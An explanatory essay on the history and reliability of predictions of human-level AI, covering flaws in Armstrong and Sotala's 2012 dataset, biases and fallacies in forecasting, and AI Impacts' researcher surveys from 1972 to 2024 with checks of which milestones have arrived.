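*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), based on work with the data for AI Impacts, reports that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority", the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had reported for experts. Both agreed that their finding was based on an error.

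"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. It did not include experts who gave reasons. As a result, the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were in both groups because they had given reasons only some of the time. Grace found only about ten entries that were plainly in the wrong group, but thirty more were doubtful for other reasons.

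The correction removed the evidence that experts' predictions about AI are no different from amateurs', but nobody can know whether experts' predictions are more accurate until human-level AI arrives.

Armstrong supplied new figures that sorted the forecasters into four groups by their work, separating AGI researchers, who work specifically on general AI, from other AI researchers. AI Impacts used the same groups to calculate median dates from its own edited version of the data, which had 65 predictions left after it removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person.

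| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. But the tendency is weaker than it first seemed: 36% of predictions fell within a ten-year span in the original analysis, while the same share is spread over fifteen years in the new one. AI researchers outside AGI were almost as likely to put AI more than 75 years away. The medians for futurists and for "others" come from only six people each.

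The 65 predictions also do not represent AI researchers in general. Muehlhauser found that 46 of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. A co-founder of MIRI was among the futurists, and MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. People with friends in machine learning might have collected quite different predictions.

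### Why failed predictions look short

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions. A prediction can fail only after its date has passed, so a collection of failed predictions contains too many short-term ones.

Suppose thirty people predict in 1980 when human-level AI will arrive, another thirty do so in 1990, and another thirty in 2000. Each time, ten say it will take 10 years, ten say 20, and ten say 30. At the end of 2010, there is still no human-level AI.

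| Wait predicted | All predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 years | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 years | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Half of the sixty failed predictions put human-level AI 10 years away, compared with a third of all ninety predictions, so the failures look more optimistic than the full set even though the way people made predictions never changed.

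If habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should therefore have been shorter than the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two sets looked alike, which suggests that habits had changed. In the example, the two sets would match if ninety more people made predictions in 2010, with sixty saying 10 years, thirty saying 20 and nobody saying 30. But with only 15 failed predictions, the match could easily be chance.

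AI Impacts made a fairer comparison by dividing the predictions at the year 2000. People predicted similar waits before and after that year. The share who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could be chance. Armstrong and Sotala may well have been right that forecasters had changed little, but their method could not show it. The clearest exception is the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. That would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

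AI Impacts notes that a reasonable forecaster can keep saying that AI is about 25 years away, even as the years pass. Suppose she thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year until it does. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 23 years is 0.97²³, or about one half, so in 1990 her median date is 2013. If 2013 comes without AI, her median date becomes 2036, and she has not contradicted herself. She would, however, have to believe that she had learned nothing from 23 years of research about how close AI was.

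### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Another theory is that fear of death biases the predictions. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2007 that people predict exciting technologies will arrive at the latest date they could still live to see. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds to computers, and found that each forecaster expected it around the year they would turn 70. Kelly says nobody kept the data.

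If the law held for human-level AI and everyone expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of about 20. In AI Impacts' data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala estimated when the forecasters behind 55 predictions would die, and found that only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

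Fear of death therefore explains little about the dates for human-level AI. AI Impacts thinks the law might still apply to predictions of mind uploading or the singularity, since either might save the forecaster's own life. Kurzweil fits the pattern, because he was born in 1948 and expects longevity escape velocity in about 2032, when he would be 84. But he is one person, and he says he worked out his dates from trends in technology.

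### Optimists in the field and in print

The data give more support to selection effects, which make the recorded predictions earlier than the opinions of informed people in general. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already think AI is close have more reason to make a career of it. Similarly, people who think general AI is close have more reason to specialise in it. Consistent with this, AGI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers.

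The strongest objection to attributing the gap to selection bias is that AGI researchers may know something the others don't. The data can't show whether expertise or selection produced the gap, so AI Impacts treats its size, about two decades, as a probable upper limit on the bias between these groups.

Selection also affects which opinions get published. People who expect AI in ten years are more likely to write a book about it than people who expect it in two hundred. People who compile predictions can add to this bias. If they count predictions that AI will arrive by 2029 and ignore predictions that it won't, the results will look early whatever most people believe. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, which the original dataset recorded as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor.

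To estimate this effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. Surveys should be less affected, because most people agree to take part before they know the questions and have nothing to promote. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements did, and the rest gave similar ones. AI Impacts put the overall difference at less than a decade, which is a very rough figure. Surveys can still be biased if optimists are more likely to respond, and Grace and colleagues had to check for this in their 2023 survey.

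A bias of that size can't explain the worst misses, such as Simon's deadline for machines that could do any work a man can do, which passed at least 41 years ago. But selection may explain why people remember Simon. Muehlhauser found that nearly all early AI publications gave no dates for human-level machines. He thinks most researchers of the time may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it.

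Collectors of predictions can classify even a well-known person differently depending on which remarks they find. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, includes Claude Shannon among the early optimists, quoting his 1961 prediction that within 10 or 15 years laboratories would produce something close to the robots of science fiction. Muehlhauser counts Shannon as a sceptic because of other remarks he made that year and in 1963.

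### The first-step fallacy

Other explanations concern how forecasters reason and what they stand to gain. Nobody has tested these explanations against a collection of predictions, so they are plausible but unproven. Critics mostly support them with examples chosen after the forecasts had failed.

Armstrong and Sotala thought the basic problem was a lack of feedback. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AI in 25 years may never find out. This is a good reason to expect large errors, but it doesn't explain why the predicted dates would be too early.

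Hubert Dreyfus attributed the missed predictions to what he called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) applies the term to people who assume that all progress in AI lies on one continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, brings the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said that by the same logic the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the Moon.

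The Logic Theorist shows why this mistake is tempting. It proved 38 theorems, 73% of those on its list, but these were a far smaller share of what a mathematician can do, and the combinatorial explosion made longer proofs much harder. Researchers knew about the mistake by 1982, when *Fortune* magazine warned that AI researchers had often made it.

The diagnosis doesn't fit every case, because some first steps do lead to much more capable systems. Mitchell cites Deep Blue, Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as systems that people called steps towards something larger. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess, and Watson failed in medicine. But OpenAI developed GPT-3's approach, with more computing power and further training, into models that can do far more. A critic in 2021 could not have known from the fallacy alone that GPT-3 would lead further than the other two.

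Dreyfus also misjudged what machines could do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robot arms can now beat human beginners at the game.

### Moravec's paradox

Forecasters may also have misjudged which tasks were difficult. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to give computers adult performance in intelligence tests or checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had improved the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving over a very long time, and that they work so well that people don't notice how much they do. Abstract reasoning is recent by comparison, so it feels hard even when the steps are simple enough to program.

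A forecaster who overlooks this will assume that a machine that can beat an adult at checkers will soon have a child's abilities. Simon made a similar assumption when he said that everything interesting in thought takes longer than 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". He was treating face recognition as an uninteresting part of the problem, but it took researchers decades longer to achieve than checkers.

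The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which problems will be hard. Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. If they leave these out, the remaining tasks will seem to follow the paradox.

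Machine translation supports his criticism. Shannon and the American advisory committee thought it very hard in the 1960s, but in 2021 Mitchell listed it among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. In the same passage she listed conversation among the hardest, but within two years language models were holding long conversations with the public. The paradox describes the history of robots fairly well, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict progress in language.

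### Misleading names and missing bodies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. They are the first-step fallacy, which treats progress on narrow tasks as a step toward general intelligence; the belief that tasks easy for people will be easy for machines; the misleading use of human words for programs; and the assumption that intelligence is entirely in the brain.

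Mitchell calls the misleading words "wishful mnemonics", a term from a 1976 article by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could tell what it did. Mitchell makes the same complaint about tests. A program can do well on a test of language understanding by learning statistical shortcuts, much as the pneumonia networks learned to recognise hospitals. Yet machines that beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of reading tasks, were described in headlines as understanding language better than people.

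A bad name may well mislead the public, and Mitchell thinks it affects experts too. But nobody has shown that researchers who use such words predict earlier dates. Her example is also somewhat weaker now, because later language models can summarise many kinds of documents and answer questions about them, which is closer to what the test's name describes.

Mitchell makes a more ambitious argument about the body. Psychologists and neuroscientists have found that people's abstract ideas draw on physical experience, and that the brain systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving. She therefore doubts that a computer with the brain's speed and the right software would be enough for human-level intelligence. Kapor had given a similar reason for betting against Kurzweil.

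The weakness in this argument is that its evidence comes from humans, and a machine might become intelligent in a different way. Without bodies, language models have learned a great deal from text, including much of the common sense that Mitchell said nobody knew how to give a machine. The argument is stronger for physical work, which matters for any definition of human-level AI that includes jobs such as plumbing or nursing.

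### Hardware without software

Many later forecasts relied on the speed of computers, as Moravec's and Kurzweil's did. Armstrong and Sotala call these "Moore's law hence AI" arguments. They distinguish "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, from "insight", which is progress that depends on new ideas. People can often predict grind reasonably well, as video-game companies do when they announce release dates. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom guess, for example, when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. A forecast that treats AI as grind is valid only if the forecaster can show that AI needs no new insight, and many forecasters skip this step.

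Mitchell criticises a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton on these grounds. Hinton said that a machine would probably need trillions of connections, like the brain, to understand documents at a human level. The largest networks then had billions, and he was sure that "the hardware people will fix that". This forecast has proved more accurate than his remarks about radiologists. Engineers have since built much larger networks, which read documents far better than earlier ones. Hardware was a large part of what was missing, but researchers also needed new designs, such as the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

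Forecasters in the 1960s tended to neglect hardware, so neglect of software can't explain the earliest misses. Simon and Minsky thought they were close to the right programs, but they underestimated how much computing those programs would need. In 1961 Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 needed only more memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

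### Money and attention

Researchers who need grants and companies that need investors have a reason to promise results soon. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

This might also account for the popularity of dates 15 to 25 years away, which are close enough to attract interest but too distant for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. AI Impacts considers the evidence for this theory weak, and it doesn't fit Simon and Newell, whose ten-year forecast came due during their careers. In an online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant suspects technology executives of always predicting the breakthrough the same number of years away. Listing each executive's predictions in order would test this, since the predicted date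 would have to move one year later each year.

Money doesn't always lead researchers to exaggerate. In 1984, when investors were putting money into expert systems, senior AI researchers held a public discussion to warn their colleagues about inflated expectations. McDermott, who chaired it, introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

It is also hard to tell whether people make a forecast out of self-interest or because they believe it. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving software a year later. He was wrong, and he had cars to sell, but he may have believed what he said.

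### Moving the target

Defenders of AI sometimes say the early forecasters were less wrong than they appear, because critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Their usual example is chess, which few people still called the core of human intellect after Deep Blue won.

Critics had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence, because Deep Blue won without being able to do anything else. Regardless of that change, Simon and Newell missed their chess deadline by their own definition.

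Definitions can also become easier to meet. Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that cars already on the road would qualify. Many forecasters also never shared a target. AI Impacts found that people who predict when AI will arrive are sometimes thinking of different events, and that some give the year when it becomes more likely than not while others give the year when it is almost certain. These differences must explain some apparent misses and disagreements, but nobody has measured how many.

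### What the early misses mean for forecasts made today

Every prediction of human-level AI that has expired so far was too early. This was inevitable, because a prediction can turn out to be too late only after human-level AI arrives. In 1996, every expired prediction of a computer world chess champion had also been too early. Anyone who concluded that the next forecast would be too early as well would have been wrong, because a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

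The familiar quotations also represent fewer independent failures than they seem to. Muehlhauser examined the view that AI has gone through repeated waves of hype and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s, he found, was mostly about expert systems. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy knew one another's work and shared many assumptions, so their failed predictions resemble a single repeated mistake.

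Experts have also sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. They would not have been surprised if they generally predicted advances too early.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that he could learn little from old forecasting exercises about how far off long-range forecasts usually are. The forecasts were often too vague to judge as right or wrong, and forecasters had rarely said how confident they were.

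The early misses count against a present-day forecast that repeats the old reasoning, for instance by treating one impressive demonstration as proof that the rest is nearly done. But we can't use them to work out how many years to add to every forecast. Armstrong and Sotala's more limited lesson was that anyone who predicts AI should be much less certain. Ana, the imaginary forecaster who gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, could follow their advice by raising the first figure to 15% and giving more probability to dates after 2070, while keeping her median at 2045.

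## What surveys of AI researchers have found, 1972–2024

People who publish predictions of human-level AI tend to expect it soon, so several researchers have polled the field directly. Their surveys have grown from 67 computer scientists in 1972 to thousands of published researchers in the 2020s. In the most recent round of the largest series, the median prediction for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the same survey asked about every job instead of every task, the median was 2098.

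### From Michie's poll to AI Impacts

In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Nearly all chose 20 years or more, splitting roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The middle answer was 50 years, or 2022.

The next polls that people still cite came from small conferences. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned 35 at a meeting on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011, and James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled about 60 at that year's AGI conference. Barrat and Goertzel let each person define AGI, and just over 40% of their respondents expected it before 2030. AGI specialists give some of the earliest dates in the field, so these polls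 are weak evidence of what other AI researchers thought.

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to reach more kinds of people by writing to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, summarizes the result as a one in two chance of high-level machine intelligence "around 2040-2050" and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

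Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a range because the groups disagreed. Across all 170 respondents, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but 72 of them came from the AGI conferences, where 65% of those invited replied. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050, and only 29 of them answered. Müller and Bostrom also excluded from the medians anyone who answered "never", as seven people did for the 50% date.

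In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues began inviting everyone who had recently published at leading conferences to their surveys, so that invitations no longer depended on enthusiasm for AGI. They reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, and AI Impacts repeated its own in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

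| Survey | People asked | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | – | Show adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| Baum and the Goertzels, 2009 | AGI conference | 21 | – | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, January 2011 | Oxford conference | 35 | 41% | Reach human level | 2050 |
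| Barrat and Goertzel, 2011 | AGI conference | About 60 | – | Be AGI, as each respondent defined it | Between 2030 and 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Four groups | 170 | 31% | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, mid-2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 296 | 17% | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
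| AI Impacts, mid-2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% | As in 2016 | 2042 |

The 2024 results appeared in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the group's 2023 survey was larger.

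### How the answers become a date

For each survey, AI Impacts emails everyone who published at the chosen venues in the previous year and whose address it can find. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, which brought invitations to about 20,000. It offers respondents $50 and sends many reminders.

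AI Impacts gives half of the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks for the probability of an event by each one. It gives the other half fixed probabilities and asks for the years. It then fits a gamma distribution, a flexible type of probability curve, to each person's three answers and averages the curves, giving the two kinds of question equal weight.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose a respondent gives an event a 5% chance of happening within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50. The simplest kind of gamma distribution, which has the same chance in every year, fits these answers to within a percentage point and reaches 50% after 120 years. A lognormal curve, also a standard choice, fits slightly better and reaches 50% after 153 years. The respondent gave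 no opinion about either date. This problem is worst for events that people think are far away, because the curve then has to extend well past the last year they were asked about.

The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put HLMI in 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Grace and colleagues had seen a difference in the same direction in earlier rounds, and they don't know which form is more accurate.

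### 2061, 2059, 2047, 2042

The median date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2059. (AI Impacts later recalculated the second figure as 2060 after cleaning the data.) In the next survey, the median was 12 or 13 years earlier. Between the 2022 survey and that one, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots.

Neither the change in venues nor the form of the questions explains the fall. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues made no notable difference to opinion. Respondents who were asked how likely HLMI was by fixed years gave later dates than the other group, but in 2023 even they predicted an earlier date than both groups combined had in 2022.

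It is less clear why the respondents changed their forecasts. AI Impacts also asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. If researchers had based their HLMI date on the tasks machines still had to master, a one-year change in the tasks would hardly have moved that date by 13 years. They may have decided that the hardest tasks, which were not on the list, would follow quickly. Or a year of impressive chatbots may have changed their view of the field as a whole more than their view of any particular task.

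Individual forecasts also vary enormously around the median. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post about that year's round, shows the individual curves and notes that for almost any combination of year and probability, someone holds roughly that view. Larger samples have let AI Impacts measure the average more precisely but have not reduced the spread. Many respondents seem unaware of how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

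A median of 2042 seems to support the popular belief that AI will match people by about 2045, but it does not support Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045, which involves machines far beyond human ability. AI Impacts asked about such machines separately. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Someone who shares those estimates and expects HLMI in the 2040s would think such machines most likely to arrive in the second half of the century.

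### Every task, but not every job

AI Impacts asks some respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. Their dates have been much later in every round.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after. It might arrive first, since some tasks aren't part of any job. AI Impacts also assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents were alike. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

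Portfolio reports that the researchers still could not explain the gap after the 2024 round. Some respondents may have been thinking of adoption, as Grace and colleagues suggested. Their other suggestion, that FAOL respondents allowed for disruption to science, seems too weak to explain a gap this large. It would move the median from 2047 to 2116 only if respondents thought something was very likely to hold science back for decades, and few people who expect that would choose a career in AI.

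The respondents' own examples are evidence against another suggested explanation, that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name a job that would be among the last that machines could take over, then sorted the answers into categories. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56, ahead of management and the arts. If respondents had mainly doubted robots' physical skill, one would expect more of them to have named jobs such as plumber or electrician.

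The order of the questions may be a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would take even longer to automate. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. The HLMI group answered a question about "every task" without first having to think of specific ones. AI Impacts could test this explanation by giving some people the list of jobs before the HLMI question.

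Respondents seem to react more to the general picture a question gives them than to its exact terms. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is much easier than doing every task, which a survey three years earlier had asked about, yet the median answer barely changed, from 2061 to 2060. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the date by decades.

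No single date represents the opinion of AI researchers. Journalists usually quote the HLMI figure, but someone who wanted to reassure the public could quote the FAOL figure from the same survey with equal justification. A summary of the 2024 round needs both dates, 2042 and 2098. Answers to the two questions are closer for the near future. In 2023, the average chance reached 10% by 2027 for HLMI and by 2037 for FAOL. Under either wording, researchers see a real chance of such machines by the late 2030s, but the date at which they consider the odds even depends on the wording.

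A small poll from October 2026 had a similar problem. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's biggest risk"), 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, but 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These figures total 118%, so at least 18% must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would within five years. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking about events that anybody can check, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does with the length of software task that AI can complete.

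### Which milestones have arrived

Nobody can check the dates for HLMI or FAOL yet. The narrower tasks are a better test, because many of their dates have passed. If a group forecasts well, AI should be able to do about half of the tasks by the year the group gave each one a 50% chance.

| Task | 50% date | What has happened | Arrival compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Programs were still losing to people in the game's annual AI contest | Late |
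| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, using more than the video | Late, as worded |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots shown in 2025 could fold clothes, but more slowly | Late |
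| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models did this for most major languages by about 2023 | About on time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 | About 3 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 | About 3 years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best student scored 90 | About 25 years early |

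These dates all come from the 2016 round, and the errors run in both directions. Machines took longer than predicted to do tasks that involve seeing and handling things, or reacting to a game on a screen. They could write, program and do mathematics sooner than predicted, mostly because of large language models. Because these early arrivals share a cause, they are weaker evidence that researchers were generally too pessimistic than four or five separate surprises would be.

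The Putnam forecast, which gave a date of 2050, was by far the least accurate. Students take the exam in a single day, and most score close to zero. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested its model in 2025 on questions that were already public and let it use a large amount of computing power, so the comparison with students isn't quite fair. A fairer test would reduce the model's margin over students, but 2050 would still be too late.

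Some of the late results are also debatable. AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". A laboratory might have been able to build a system that beat the best Angry Birds players by 2019 but had other priorities. A late arrival is therefore harder to prove than an early one, which takes only a single demonstration.

The 2022 round is harder to judge. AI Impacts kept all of the 2016 tasks on its list, including any that machines could arguably already do. The gamma curves start at the date of the survey, so they can only give future dates. The 2022 forecast for simple Python code, which Codex had written the year before, was therefore bound to be too late, whatever the respondents knew. This also reduces the apparent shift towards earlier dates in 2023, because the dates for some of the 32 tasks could not move any earlier.

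Respondents in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do each of three tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model. AI has reached at least one of these milestones early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, and that some staff at leading AI companies delegate all of their coding. Systems that can do such work can easily fine-tune a model without help. They can probably build a payment website too, though it would also have to be secure. Listeners often can't tell AI songs from human ones, but convincingly imitating a particular star is harder.

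The same respondents expected AI to take longer to master research. They predicted that it would replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 2035 and research and write one in 2042. They expected it to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 2045, and to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. After the Putnam result, the dates for mathematics look much too late.

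Survey respondents may have misjudged their own profession most of all. In 2016 they expected AI researchers to keep their jobs long after surgeons, and in 2023 they expected computing and mathematics jobs to take longest to automate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues instead that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it takes place on computers and success is easy to measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, as of November 2026. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents were doing 5.7 days of work for every day of human work.

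Those figures come from companies that sell AI, and they measure how much work machines do, not whether machines can replace researchers. GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve, and people still decided what to work on. But if AI research were going to be the last profession automated, we would not expect researchers to have handed over most of their programming within three years of the survey.

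Accurate short-term forecasts would not make the long-term ones reliable. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to manage most of the 39 tasks within ten years, and each task was a single, fairly concrete ability. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires all abilities at once, so one difficult task, perhaps a physical one, could delay it for years even if AI mastered all the others earlier than predicted.

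### Criticisms of the surveys

Most critics have focused on who responds. When Grace (2024) presented the third round in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly doubted the value of a survey that 85% of recipients ignored. The commenter thought that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened it, and would have answered differently if they had.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A larger survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts also criticises that survey for excluding about 20% of its completed responses. AI Impacts later excluded 23% from its own 2024 round, although it gave a reason.

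A survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample, so the other evidence against bias matters more. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so it is unlikely that many people quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of very advanced AI gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as other respondents.

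That last check is about risk, so it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased. AI Impacts has less evidence about the dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did. Correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier, but by less than a year even if half of those invited had studied in Asia. AI Impacts can adjust for traits it can look up, such as country or sex, but it has no way to look up the opinions of people who never replied.

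Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has come to regard AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. The worry is that people from that movement might design a survey to produce alarming answers. AI Impacts says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of it on payments to make the sample more representative. This is reasonable, but a researcher's own beliefs can influence a question without pressure from funders. The better safeguard is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and has kept them almost the same since 2016. Any slant in the wording would affect every round, so it would not explain why the predicted HLMI date moved earlier.

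AI Impacts says some questions have few answers because it shows most questions to only a random part of the sample, to keep the survey short. Some people have also taken the small numbers as a sign that respondents refused to answer, but AI Impacts reports that on average 96% of those who see a question answer it. The question that people skipped most, at 10%, was when machines could take over the job of AI researcher.

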